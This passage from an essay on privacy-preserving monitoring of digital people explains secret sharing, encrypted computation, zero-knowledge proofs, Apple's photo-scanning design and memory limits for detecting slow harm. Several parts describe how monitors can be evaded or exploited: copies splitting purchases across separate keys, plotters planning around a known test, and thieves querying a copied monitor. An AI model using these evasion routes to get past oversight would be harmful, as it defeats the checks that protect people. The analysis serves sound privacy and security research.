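Erasing the visit may also wrong the inspector, if it is a digital person too. Hanson, though, thinks ems would see the end of a short-lived copy as something they chose not to remember rather than as a death. Shulman mentions a similar view, that replacing an emulation with a copy from the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a night of carousing.

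That view is far from universal. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. Just over a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. The inspector's case is harder in one way, because the copy that continues never had the experiences of the one that ended.

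If inspectors visited a billion digital people every month and spent one subjective hour on each, they would lose about 1.4 million years of experience every year. Volunteers might agree to this, but Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent isn't a reliable safeguard when someone can copy one unusually compliant individual into a huge exploited workforce. An inspector that returns to the same saved state after every visit would be particularly easy to exploit, because it would always think it was on its first day and could never tire of the job.

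Hanson's spurs can retire instead of ending, and running a retired em slowly would cost very little. But a retired inspector would still remember what it saw, and someone could steal or question it, so the people it searched would be at risk for as long as it lived. A program with no experiences of its own would avoid this conflict between the inspector's survival and their privacy, if it could judge criminal plans well enough to be trusted with the verdict.

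## The case for computing on records that nobody can read

An inspector that keeps no records of its own can detect harm that builds up slowly only if somebody keeps an archive for it to search, and whoever keeps the archive can usually read it. Cryptography might prevent this, because several techniques let computers work on records that stay encrypted. A monitor could in principle link years of someone's actions, and nobody, including its operator, could read them unless the actions met a condition fixed in advance.

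*A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel, 2021) uses bag searches to illustrate how a security check could reveal less private information. A police officer who looks through a bag for a weapon sees everything else in it, while a sniffer dog reveals only whether the bag contains explosives. Garfinkel sees no fundamental reason why learning the one fact that matters for security should require learning anything else. If a program can check private data, its operator should be able to run it without ever holding the data in readable form.

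Garfinkel sketches how this could work for a whole country. Phone and internet companies keep their own customers' data, and no government agency collects it. The agency writes a program to recognise some type of crime, and an independent body tests how often the program flags innocent people. The companies and the agency run it jointly on hidden data. The agency receives only a list of people the program flags as suspicious enough, and needs a judge's approval to learn more about them. Garfinkel considered this infeasible in 2021 because it needed much better AI and cryptography that takes much less computation. AI, at least, has improved a great deal since then.

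### Three points on a curve

Secret sharing, invented in 1979, splits a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of them recovers it and any smaller number reveals nothing. An overseer could split a record's key this way, so that nobody could open the record without the chosen number of pieces.

Suppose a monitor encrypts a digital person's action history with the key 7. To keep the numbers small, there are only 11 possible keys, from 0 to 10, and all arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts. A computer picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and forms the curve

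f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x² (mod 11).

The key is f(0), the curve's value at zero. Each of the four machine parts releases one point on the curve, and that point stays locked until the person orders that part.

| Part | Month | x | 7 + 3x + 2x² | Point released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 12 | (1, 1) |
| B | 8 | 2 | 21 | (2, 10) |
| C | 16 | 3 | 34 | (3, 1) |
| D | 24 | 4 | 51 | (4, 7) |

Only one curve of this form passes through any three of the points, so any three give the key:

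| Parts ordered | Formula for f(0) | Result | Modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3·1 − 3·10 + 1 | −26 | 7 |
| A, B, D | −1 − 2·10 + 4·7 | 7 | 7 |
| A, C, D | 2·1 − 2·1 + 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B, C, D | 6·10 − 8·1 + 3·7 | 73 | 7 |

After the orders for A and B, the monitor can work out only that f(0) = 3 − 30 + f(3), which is f(3) + 6 modulo 11. f(3) could be anything from 0 to 10, and each value gives a different key. Because the computer chose the curve at random, all 11 keys remain equally likely. The same is true for any other pair of parts. A real system would use a key with at least 2¹²⁸ possibilities, so that nobody could try them all.

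This curve would open the plotter's history in month 16, eight months before the machine could exist. Someone who bought part A three times would release the same point three times, so their history would stay private, whereas the fading risk score would have flagged them. But a threshold of three is easier to reach by accident. If 1% of a billion people buy each part independently, about 4,000 innocent people buy at least three of the four, compared with about 10 who buy all four. Adding an x³ term to the curve would raise the threshold to four and keep the history closed until month 24.

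If four copies of one mind each buy a different part, they release one point on each of four unrelated curves, and the overseer can't decrypt any of their records. The overseer could give the whole family a single curve, but then innocent purchases by different copies would be counted together. If each of forty copies had a 1% chance of buying each part, the family would have about an 11% chance of buying at least three of the four.

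David Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor used a related idea in 1988 to design electronic cash that keeps its owner anonymous unless they spend the same coin twice. In a later, simpler version, each coin hides a straight line whose value at zero is the owner's identity. When the owner pays, the shop picks a random x and receives the line's value there. Suppose the line is 7 + 3x, again modulo 11. A shop that picks x = 2 gets 2, and one that picks x = 5 gets 0. Either point alone is consistent with every possible identity, but the bank can use both to work out the line and recover the identity, 7.

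Electronic cash is the clearest example of a record that exposes only wrongdoers, because the offence, spending the same coin twice, is easy to define. But it assumes that people aren't copied along with their wallets. Two copies of a digital person could each honestly spend a coin that both remember owning, and the bank would identify that person as a cheat.

### Comparing lists without showing them

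The four locked points need a lock that opens for listed parts without anyone reading the other orders. Private set intersection can provide one. It lets two parties find the items that appear on both of their lists without showing each other the rest. A simple version takes four steps:

1. The overseer has a list of suspicious parts, and the digital person has a list of orders. A public rule turns each item's name into a mathematical object, usually a point on an elliptic curve.
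2. The overseer scrambles its items with a secret number, and the person scrambles theirs with a different one.
3. They swap lists, and each scrambles the other's list again.
4. The order of the two scramblings makes no difference, so an item on both lists ends up with the same value, while everything else looks random.

Whoever compares the final lists learns which of the person's orders match the overseer's items, but neither party learns what else is on the other's list.

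In 2014 Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, proposed a way for police to search phone records that stay encrypted. Federal agents had caught the High Country Bandits, a pair of bank robbers, with the help of bulk records from mobile phone towers, which they searched for a phone that had been near several robberies. Such a search is effective, but Quartz's *Researchers say you can surveil everyone and see only the criminals* points out that it also gives the police the records of everyone else who was nearby. With an "intersection warrant", the lists of phones near each robbery would stay encrypted, and investigators could decrypt only the phones that appeared on all of them. Several agencies would have to take part, so none could decrypt the lists alone.

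Computing on encrypted records takes a manageable amount of time. In a follow-up paper, *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016) picked out potential targets from 150,000 encrypted records within 10 minutes. They also built an encrypted version of the NSA's method of tracing contacts of contacts of contacts, which produced 27,000 encrypted records in under two minutes. If the time for intersection grows in proportion to the number of records, comparing the customer lists of four suppliers with 10 million customers each would take a little under two days, even at 2016 speeds.

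That comparison wouldn't need a central archive, because each supplier could keep its own list. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a way for many organisations to find only the items that appear on at least *t* of their lists. Each organisation creates one share of a secret for every item it holds, and matching shares combine only if there are at least *t* of them. Because shares reveal nothing about the items they belong to, a simple program has to try every combination. For four suppliers with 10 million customers each and a threshold of four, that means 10²⁸ combinations. When the threshold equals the number of organisations, as it does here, the steps in the paper's method are proportional to the length of a list times the square of the number of organisations, or about 160 million.

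A variant in *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025) also reveals which organisations hold each matching item. This would help an investigator see where a suspect bought the parts, but it exposes more about an innocent hobbyist who reaches the threshold.

Neither version stops a participant from lying about its own list. A supplier that wanted to identify a rival's customers could add likely names to its own list and see which ones match. The bandits also suited the method unusually well, because the police knew where and when the crimes had happened. An overseer looking for a plot that hasn't yet harmed anyone has no crime scenes whose records it could compare.

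### Arithmetic on hidden numbers

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties run any program on their combined data while each keeps its own data secret. Suppose two suppliers want to know how many suspicious parts a customer has bought from them in total. The first has sold the customer one part and the second has sold two. Each supplier splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it modulo 11, and sends one piece to each of three computers run by different organisations.

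| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Sum modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First supplier | 4 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Second supplier | 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Each computer's total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each computer adds up the pieces it has received, which look random, and the three totals add up to 3. The computers can also check whether the combined total has reached a threshold and reveal only the answer, but then they have to keep exchanging messages, which account for much of the overhead.

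The method is already useful for small problems. In 2008 more than a thousand bidders used it in a Danish sugar beet auction without showing their bids to each other or to an auctioneer. Researchers also designed a system for Estonia that would find VAT fraud by comparing companies' declared sales and purchases, though the country never adopted it. Larger programs are slow to run. Garfinkel reports that with the best systems of the time, training a neural network took about a thousand times longer than usual.

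If the computers' owners pool their pieces, they can read everything. Garfinkel describes protocols in which one honest participant is enough to keep the data private. An organisation that represents digital people could therefore run one of the computers, and the others could not read anyone's history without its help. But this organisation might also be able to block a justified alarm by switching its computer off.

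Homomorphic encryption lets a single computer do all the computation on data it can't read. In a toy version, the secret key is 1001. To encrypt a 1, someone adds a small odd number to a multiple of 1001, and to encrypt a 0, they add a small even number. Anyone with the key can decrypt the encrypted number by dividing it by 1001 and checking whether the remainder is odd or even.

Suppose the encrypted checklist for the four parts reads 5012, 8013, 2005 and 4013. The remainders are 7, 5, 3 and 9. All are odd, so every entry is a 1 and the person has bought all four parts. A monitor without the key can't tell this, but it can multiply the four numbers. The product has a remainder of 7 × 5 × 3 × 9 = 945, which is odd, so it means "alarm". If the person hadn't bought part C, that entry might have been 2004, with a remainder of 2. The product's remainder would then have been 630, which is even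 and means "no alarm". In both cases, the monitor computes the verdict in encrypted form and can't read either the entries or the result.

The small numbers grow with every multiplication, and the answer becomes unreliable once their product exceeds 1001. In 2009 Craig Gentry invented the first scheme that could keep calculating indefinitely. It and its successors are slow, partly because the encrypted numbers are enormous. A well-optimised version in 2014 might manage no more than 50 multiplications per second on an ordinary computer, and Garfinkel very roughly estimates that computing on data encrypted this way is a billion times less efficient than computing on unencrypted data. These figures are between five and twelve years old, so the schemes are probably more efficient today.

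Someone also has to hold the key. An overseer who holds it can decrypt the checklist as easily as the verdict, while a watched person who holds it can lie about the verdict. One solution is to split the key between several organisations that agree to decrypt only verdicts, though people then have to trust them. Another is functional encryption, in which a special key reveals the answer to one chosen question and nothing else. Garfinkel found that researchers had barely explored its uses.

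Running the forgetful inspector in encrypted form would make its saved copies useless to a thief. But if multiparty computation slowed a mind down a thousandfold, an inspection that normally takes an hour would take six weeks. An inspector that normally runs at a thousand times human speed could still work as fast as a human detective after that slowdown. If the slowdown were a billionfold, the same one-hour inspection would take about 114,000 years. Garfinkel notes that the available computing power has historically grown about a hundredfold per decade. At that rate, it would take 45 years to make up a factor of a billion.

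### Proving a clean record

A digital person could also keep their own history and prove to the overseer that it contains no forbidden combination. This requires a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In the classic illustration, the prover claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The prover swaps the colours at random, covers every country, and lets the checker uncover any two neighbours. They then repeat this with a new random swap each time. The checker sees only two different colours in each round, and because of the swaps, can't combine the rounds to work out the whole map. On a map with 100 borders, someone without a valid colouring could fool the checker in up to 99% of rounds, but their chance of passing 2,000 rounds is at most about two in a billion. Mathematicians can translate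 a claim such as "my records pass this test" into a puzzle of this kind, although practical systems use faster methods.

For a digital person, the scheme might work as follows:

1. A gateway, meaning the computer through which the person's actions reach the outside world, gives the person a signed receipt for each action. It also posts a sealed fingerprint of the receipt to a public log.
2. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the action, but the person can't alter the receipt without breaking the match.
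3. Every month the person proves that they hold a receipt for every fingerprint in the log, and that the receipts don't include all four parts.
4. The overseer checks the proof against the log.

From the proof, the overseer learns only that the person's record is clean, and there is no central archive to steal. Checking a modern proof is quick, but producing one takes far more computing than running the test. Companies already use such proofs for important secrets. The blog post *The Proof They Couldn't Publish* describes how Google proved in 2026, without publishing the circuit, that it had a more efficient quantum circuit for breaking a widely used type of encryption.

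People who lose their receipts can't prove their innocence, and the overseer may treat a missing proof as an alarm. The watched person also has to run the test. In the simplest version, they therefore know exactly what it looks for, and a plotter can plan around it. If four copies of a plotter each bought one of the parts they needed, each could still produce a valid proof, so the overseer would have to demand a joint proof from all the copies.

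Every action still passes through the gateway in readable form and reaches its recipient that way. None of these techniques prevents a dishonest operator of the gateway from keeping a second, unencrypted copy. The person can't be allowed to run the gateway alone, since they could leave the order for part C out of the record. Someone else has to run it, perhaps on hardware that even its owner can't open.

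### Apple's thirty photographs

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to combine private set intersection with secret sharing on a very large scale. iPhones would check photographs being uploaded to iCloud against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the mathematics, and Apple (2021) explains the safeguards in a separate review.

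1. The phone calculates a fingerprint of each picture, called a NeuralHash, which is meant to stay the same if someone crops or resizes the picture.
2. It uploads the picture with an encrypted voucher. The voucher contains a low-resolution copy of the picture and one point on a curve that belongs to that account.
3. Apple's server can open the outer layer of the voucher only if the fingerprint is on the list. The phone can't tell whether it was.
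4. The copies have a second layer of encryption, whose key is hidden in the curve. The server can recover this key once the account has enough matches. Apple expected to start with a threshold of 30.
5. Apple's staff look at the copies and report the account if the pictures really do show abuse.

Even below the threshold, the server could have counted the vouchers whose outer layer opened. To prevent this, phones would have added fake matches that only they could tell from real ones. Bhowmick and colleagues mention protocols that hide the matches completely, but these were too demanding for a system in which phones had to handle each picture as it arrived.

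Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary photographs and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a higher rate of one in a million and promised to set a threshold of matches that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. If false matches are independent of each other, that promise looks easy to keep. Someone with a million photographs would expect one false match, and the chance of reaching a threshold of 30 would be less than 1 in 10³². But false matches may cluster, because someone who takes hundreds of similar pictures could get hundreds of similar errors. NeuralHash also proved easy to fool, since people could alter a harmless picture until it matched. Human review was the last defence against both problems.

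Apple paused the plan after an outcry and abandoned it in December 2022. When the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, asked Apple to reconsider, Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy, replied in a letter that the company could not carry out the plan without endangering its users' security and privacy (Apple, 2023). He wrote that scanning would give data thieves new opportunities, and asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured a tool built for one type of surveillance to look for political activity.

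The design's weak point was the list, and nothing in the letter suggests that the cryptography had failed. Sarah Gardner, the Heat Initiative's chief executive, had a reasonable complaint, since the design could have found many images of abuse while revealing very little about anyone else.

### Who writes the list

According to the technology blog Educated Guesswork, Apple's system was described as a search for images of child abuse, but it processed them as "just images" and would have matched pictures of a banned flag just as reliably. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of scanning on people's own devices, warns that governments can order a company to search for more than it first announced. It says that laws in the European Union, Australia and the United Kingdom already allow this.

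A longer list can undo the protection of a threshold without breaking any encryption. In the four-part example, a threshold of three opens the histories of about 4,000 innocent people in a billion. Suppose the overseer adds 96 more items, each also bought by 1% of people, and leaves the threshold at three. The system would then open about 79 million histories. The people being watched might not notice, because neither the software nor the threshold would have changed.

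Publishing the list would let people check it, but plotters could also use it to learn which parts to avoid. As a compromise, Apple planned to accept a fingerprint only if at least two child-safety organisations in different countries had submitted it, under governments independent of each other. It also planned to publish a code that identified the current list, so that users could confirm that everyone had the same one and auditors could check how Apple had put it together. Apple acknowledged that it could not inspect how the organisations produced their fingerprints, and the code could not have shown whether the shared list was a good one.

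*Bugs in our Pockets* argues that a secret list would also give foreign governments an enormous incentive to infiltrate or hack the organisations that maintain it. For decades, American and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption equipment to other governments. A list for digital people could at least require the agreement of two bodies with opposed interests, such as one chosen by humans and one chosen by digital people. Zero-knowledge proofs could also show that an agency is running the program an auditor approved, without revealing how the program works.

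The steps of a future plot are much harder to list in advance than known pictures. Adding a picture to Apple's list does not open any voucher a phone has already made for that picture. An overseer who discovered in month 12 that part A was dangerous likewise could not open the order from month 1.

The overseer could instead store everyone's complete history in encrypted form and run new tests on it as new dangers emerged. This would catch the plotter, but the history would stay private only as long as the people who approve the tests behave well. Fixing the tests permanently would remove that dependence, but the overseer would then miss plots that nobody foresaw. Better cryptography won't remove this choice, although it can require several independent people to agree before the tests change.

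An AI that judged whole histories for signs of a plot would not need a list of parts. Garfinkel thought that programs were not yet accurate enough to detect most crimes, especially rare ones such as terrorism. Cruder programs can flag people for their interests alone. *Bugs in our Pockets* says that Europol scans messages for about 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns, and predicts that scanning everyone's phone for them would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers. Today's AI would do much better, but only by forming a profile of each person inside the encrypted computation. Encryption would stop anyone from reading those profiles, but it wouldn't answer Bostrom and Shulman's worry that an AI could violate someone's privacy merely by thinking.

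Garfinkel adds that this kind of surveillance would help enforce unjust laws as effectively as just ones. Some bad laws are hard to enforce now because people are disgusted by mass snooping, and encrypted monitoring would weaken that obstacle.

### What the secrecy rests on

Two points on the curve reveal nothing about the key, no matter how much computing power an attacker has. Most of the other guarantees are weaker because they depend on some mathematical problem being too hard to solve in practice, which nobody has proved for any of these problems. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems found new algorithms that put some of these assumptions in doubt.

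| Technique | What its secrecy assumes | Effect of the autumn's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | Nothing unproved | None |
| Ordinary encryption of the stored history | The cipher, usually AES, is hard to break | No attack on full AES announced |
| Apple's private set intersection | A problem on elliptic curves is hard, and AES is secure | Unknown |
| Multiparty computation | Nothing unproved if most participants are honest and have private channels; otherwise some hard problem | Depends on the protocol |
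| Standard homomorphic encryption | Learning with errors is hard | No practical attack known |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Elliptic curves or hash functions are secure, depending on the system | Unknown for elliptic curves |

According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, solving a standard type of logic puzzle takes time that grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. In October, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI, that the hypothesis is false. This doesn't break encryption by itself. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the refutation doesn't give a practical shortcut for every difficult problem or show that P equals NP. If P did equal NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check would also be fairly easy to solve, and the assumption behind most modern cryptography would be false.

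The refutation may still matter for homomorphic encryption. Learning with errors is the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations whose answers are all slightly wrong. Standards for homomorphic encryption and for post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers, rely on this problem, according to *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024). According to a derivation in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction, some versions of the problem take less than exponential time to solve if a theorem used in the refutation holds.

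The derivation isn't a practical attack, and Smart's document doesn't present it as one. For a problem of size *N*, the new method takes about 2 to the power of *N*/√(log *N*) steps, with an unknown constant in the exponent. Even when *N* is a million, √(log *N*) is only about 4.5, so the exponent shrinks very little, and the method starts to work only at astronomical sizes. But it does show that the assumption is less solid than it looked. *Time vs Success Probability Tradeoff for SVP and BDD* (Aggarwal and Jin, 2026) shows this too. It points out that even if the underlying problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) take exponential time in the worst case, the classic security proofs guarantee only subexponential difficulty for learning with errors.

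Elliptic curves are a more immediate concern. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company's researchers, working independently, had discovered flaws in some widely used internet encryption while testing unreleased models. Because the mathematics itself is flawed, a software update can't repair the problem. According to the statement, the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

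The companies haven't named the affected algorithms. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that their statement leaves open whether elliptic curves are among them. It's sensible to assume they might be, because the US National Security Agency has responded by telling everyone to move to post-quantum methods, which replace older ones such as elliptic curves. The companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

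Elliptic curves already needed replacing. *New quantum computing advances heighten threat to elliptic curve cryptosystems* (2026) explains that a large quantum computer could break them in time that grows only with the cube of the key's length. Designers can instead build private set intersection from homomorphic encryption, which takes more computation, and some zero-knowledge proofs need only hash functions. But much of the monitor's secrecy would then depend on learning with errors and other newer assumptions, which cryptographers have had less time to attack. In July, Anthropic announced that one of its researchers, working with Claude Mythos Preview, had found an improved attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme.

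## How much a monitor must remember to catch slow harm

If a monitor could catch slow harm while storing very little, most safeguards would matter less, because there would be little to encrypt, delete or leak. How much it must store depends on the harm. If the harm is visible as too many acts of one kind, the monitor may need to store only a single number. If any earlier act might combine with any later one to cause harm, a monitor that catches every case has to store nearly the whole history.

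### Harm that a monitor can count

Suppose a digital person manages a warehouse and sends out ten parcels a day. About 1% of parcels normally go missing, but this manager is stealing some, so 2% of theirs do. A single missing parcel doesn't prove theft, because honest managers lose parcels too. The evidence is the higher rate of loss, which a monitor can track without keeping a record of any particular parcel.

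The standard method is a likelihood-ratio test. For each parcel, the monitor calculates how much more probable the result would be if the manager were a thief. A missing parcel would be twice as probable, and a delivered one very slightly less probable. The monitor keeps a running score by adding the logarithm of each ratio:

Missing: ln(0.02 / 0.01) ≈ +0.693

Delivered: ln(0.98 / 0.99) ≈ −0.010

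The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches ln(1/α), where α is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. An honest manager's score tends to fall, and the chance that it reaches the threshold is at most α, even if the monitor watches forever. If α is one in a million, the threshold is about 13.8.

A thief's score rises on average by an amount *D* per parcel, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rates:

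*D* = 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.01015 ≈ 0.0039

ln(1/α) / *D* ≈ 13.8 / 0.0039 ≈ 3,500 parcels

At ten parcels a day, that takes about a year. A better analysis of the same results would hardly shorten it. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that a test needs at least ln(1/α)/*D* observations on average if it keeps to this false alarm limit, α, and is certain to catch the thief eventually. The likelihood-ratio test, which Abraham Wald introduced in 1945, gets closer to that minimum as α shrinks.

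The wait depends heavily on how far the thief's rate is from the normal 1%:

| Parcels that go missing | Parcels needed on average | Time at ten a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 96 | 10 days |
| 2% | About 3,500 | 1 year |
| 1.1% | About 280,000 | 77 years |

A monitor can take a lifetime to detect slow harm, but the state it stores stays small. A score fits in four bytes, so the scores of a billion people would fit on a phone. Detection also takes less time for digital people who think fast and whose tasks don't depend on physical deliveries.

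A manager who turns to theft after ten honest years causes a problem for the simple version of the test. By then the score has sunk to about −114, and it would take another eight years of theft just to climb back to zero. The usual solution is a rule called CUSUM, which never lets the score fall below zero:

new score = max(old score + change, 0)

The monitor still stores one number, and the delay is again about ln(1/α)/*D*. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates CUSUM with a stream of random numbers whose average shifts slightly after the 500th. The shift is too small to see on a graph, but the score crosses its threshold 60 numbers after the shift. With a threshold half as high, it would have raised a false alarm at number 112. *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (2025) states that, among all rules that average at least a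 chosen time between false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay.

With CUSUM, α is a rate per act rather than per lifetime. An honest manager would trigger a false alarm about once every 270 years, but a billion honest managers would trigger roughly 10,000 a day. Cutting that number tenfold adds only about 590 parcels, or two months, to the detection delay.

A more serious difficulty is that honest managers lose parcels at different rates. If one manager in a thousand serves an area with bad roads and loses 2% of parcels through no fault of their own, the monitor would flag about a million innocent managers in a billion, most of them within a year or two. The guarantee of one false alarm in a million covers only managers whose true loss rate is 1%. The guarantee also assumes that parcels go missing independently, which Agrawal and colleagues list as a limitation of their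 own results. One crash that destroys 20 parcels would push a manager's score from zero past the threshold.

A monitor could compare each manager with their own past behavior by storing a few more numbers. It could also keep separate scores for 10,000 kinds of act, which would take about 40 kilobytes per person. But a record of how often someone does each of those things is a detailed profile, so counting protects privacy well only when the monitor counts few kinds of act.

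### When any act might matter later

Suppose a shop sells *n* kinds of item, each harmless alone but dangerous when combined with its partner item. An order for partner 7 should trigger an alarm if the buyer owns item 7, but not otherwise. The monitor doesn't know which partner anyone will order, or when.

Each person has either bought or not bought each of the *n* items, so there are 2ⁿ possible histories. Suppose two different histories leave the monitor in the same state. At least one item, say item 7, appears in only one of them. If the people with these histories both order partner 7, the monitor will treat them identically and get one of them wrong, because only one of them should trigger an alarm. A monitor that never makes a mistake therefore needs a different state for each of the 2ⁿ histories, which takes *n* bits of memory.

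Recording one bit for each of 10,000 kinds of item takes only 1,250 bytes, so storage is no obstacle. The privacy problem is that those bits show whether a person bought each item, and the monitor can't leave any of them out without making a mistake later. If the person is known to have bought exactly 50 of the items, the monitor can compress the record to about 450 bits, but those bits still identify which 50. If quantities and dates could also matter, the monitor has to keep those too.

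Nobody expects a monitor to be perfect, so the result would mean little if allowing occasional mistakes removed the need for memory. Computer scientists have studied this question as the index problem. Alice has a string of *n* bits and sends Bob one message, from which he must work out the bit at a position Alice doesn't know. If Alice feeds her string to a monitor as a purchase history and sends Bob the monitor's state, Bob can find the bit by ordering the matching partner. Any minimum length for Alice's message is therefore also a minimum for the monitor's memory.

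The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) prove that the message must grow in proportion to *n* even if Alice and Bob use randomness and sometimes make mistakes. For a random string and a random position, a standard calculation shows that the message needs at least (1 − *H*(δ))*n* bits, where δ is the error rate and *H*(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ). An error rate of 1% still requires at least 92% of the *n* bits, and an error rate of 10% requires at least 53%. The monitor can halve its memory by ignoring half of the items, but it then misses half of the dangerous pairs.

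The index problem becomes easy if Bob can talk first. He sends Alice the position, which takes about 14 bits when *n* is 10,000, and she replies with the answer. Similarly, a monitor could remember only the latest order and search an old record for its partner. The monitor would then need less memory, but somebody else would have to keep the record.

Going back to the record helps less when the question is broader, such as whether anything bought in the second year matches anything bought in the first. This is the set-disjointness problem, in which Alice and Bob each hold a set and want to know whether the sets overlap. In 1992, Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger, and separately Razborov, proved that Alice and Bob must exchange a number of bits proportional to *n*, even if they can talk back and forth and occasionally err. A monitor that reads the whole record several times from start to finish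 can therefore reduce its memory at best in proportion to the number of readings.

### Known patterns can need a large memory too

Overseers sometimes need long records only because they don't know what they are looking for. The four-item checklist, for example, needs just four bits once someone has named the parts. But some patterns need a large memory even if the overseer can describe them exactly.

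Berendsohn (2025), in *Permutation patterns in streams*, studies a program that sees a series of numbers once and must decide whether it contains a given pattern, possibly with other numbers in between. Suppose the numbers are the sizes of a million payments, all different, and the monitor is looking for four payments that keep getting larger. It needs to remember only the smallest payment so far that ends a rising series of each length from one to four. Each of these four numbers takes about 20 bits, so about 80 bits are enough for the whole stream.

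Now suppose the overseer is looking for four payments that rise, except that the second is larger than the third. Berendsohn proves that the memory needed for this pattern must grow in proportion to the number of payments, as it must for every pattern of four or more payments that doesn't steadily rise or fall. Later payments might complete any of a huge number of earlier pairs, so the monitor can't safely forget them.

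The proof allows the monitor unlimited computing power each time a number arrives and restricts only what it stores between numbers, so a more intelligent monitor would face the same limit.

These are worst-case results, and real harm may take less memory to catch. Most of what a person does, such as writing to a bereavement group, probably never forms part of anything dangerous. If every dangerous machine needed at least one of 50 rare components, a monitor could start by checking for those and begin a fuller record only for someone who bought one. The proofs show how much memory a monitor needs if any action might matter, but engineers and criminologists will have to find out how many actions do.

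### Reading the history back

A thief can also easily use the partner items to extract someone's history. The thief copies the monitor's state, feeds the copy an order for partner 1, and notes whether it raises an alarm. The thief then restores the copy and tries partner 2, and so on. After *n* tests, the thief has the full list of what the person bought. At a thousandth of a second per test, testing 10,000 items would take ten seconds.

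The thief doesn't need to understand how the monitor stores its data, because the monitor's own program does the decoding. So scrambling the file format doesn't help, and neither does using an AI monitor whose memory is millions of numbers no human can interpret. If such a monitor can catch every dangerous pair, anyone who can run it can query it about every item.

Doing the same to the warehouse monitor reveals much less. A thief could report missing parcels to a copy of it until the alarm went off. If that took seven parcels, the thief would learn that the score had been about 9, but not which parcels had gone missing or when.

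A monitor could try to stop the thief by giving only approximate answers. Suppose it reports how many items from a chosen group someone has bought. If there are three items and the answers are exact, the thief can work out the purchases by asking about each pair. If the answers are 1 for items 1 and 2, 1 for items 2 and 3, and 2 for items 1 and 3, the person must have bought items 1 and 3 but not item 2. When the answers contain errors, the thief can ask about many more groups, chosen at random, and look for a purchase history that fits all the answers.

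Mir, Muthukrishnan and colleagues (2010) use this idea in *Pan-private Algorithms* to prove a general limit. If the errors in a monitor's answers are much smaller than the square root of the number of items (1,000 for a million items), someone with a single copy of its memory can recover nearly the whole history. Giving the monitor more memory doesn't prevent this, because the leak comes from the accuracy of its answers.

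### A memory that gives nothing away

Baseball players gave urine samples for a statistical study of drug use, but the samples later became evidence in a criminal investigation, which exposed 104 players who had tested positive. In *Pan-Private Streaming Algorithms*, Dwork, Naor and colleagues (2010) use this case to argue that people need protection from later uses of the data a collector holds. They propose *pan-privacy*, which applies differential privacy to the monitor's internal state as well as its published output.

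Let *S* and *S′* be two streams of everybody's acts that differ only in the acts of one person, however many there are. A monitor is pan-private if, for every set *E* of possible combinations of state and output,

P((state, output) ∈ *E* | *S*) ≤ e^ε · P((state, output) ∈ *E* | *S′*).

An intruder who sees the monitor's memory once, along with its published output, can therefore learn very little about whether any given person was in the stream. The definition assumes that the monitor reads each act, updates its state and deletes the act in one step that nobody can interrupt. *Pan-Private Uniformity Testing* (Amin, Joseph and Mao, 2020) explains that the definition suits someone who trusts the monitor's operator today but worries about a court order or a new owner later.

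Suppose an overseer wants to know what share of a population has bought part A. Dwork and colleagues adapt the coin-flip survey method, here with ε = 0.4:

1. The monitor picks 10,000 people at random and stores one bit for each, which it sets by flipping a fair coin.
2. Whenever one of them buys part A, it replaces that person's bit with a new one that has a 60% chance of being 1 (in general, ½ + ε/4).
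3. To estimate the share, it counts the 1s and corrects for the coin flips.

About 5,000 of the bits would be 1 if nobody had bought the part, and about 6,000 if everybody had. A count of 5,300 suggests that 30% of people have bought it, give or take about five percentage points. The monitor adds a little more noise before publishing the answer. A thief who finds a 1 beside Jessie's name learns almost nothing, because a 1 is only 1.2 times as likely if she bought the part as if she didn't. Buying it fifty times doesn't change that ratio, since every purchase draws a new bit from the same distribution.

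Digalakis, Karystinos and Garofalakis (2021) noticed in *Improved Pan-Private Stream Density Estimation* that this method protects people more than the chosen ε requires. A monitor that starts the bits at about 40% instead of 50% can double the gap between buyers and non-buyers within the same limit, so it needs a much smaller sample.

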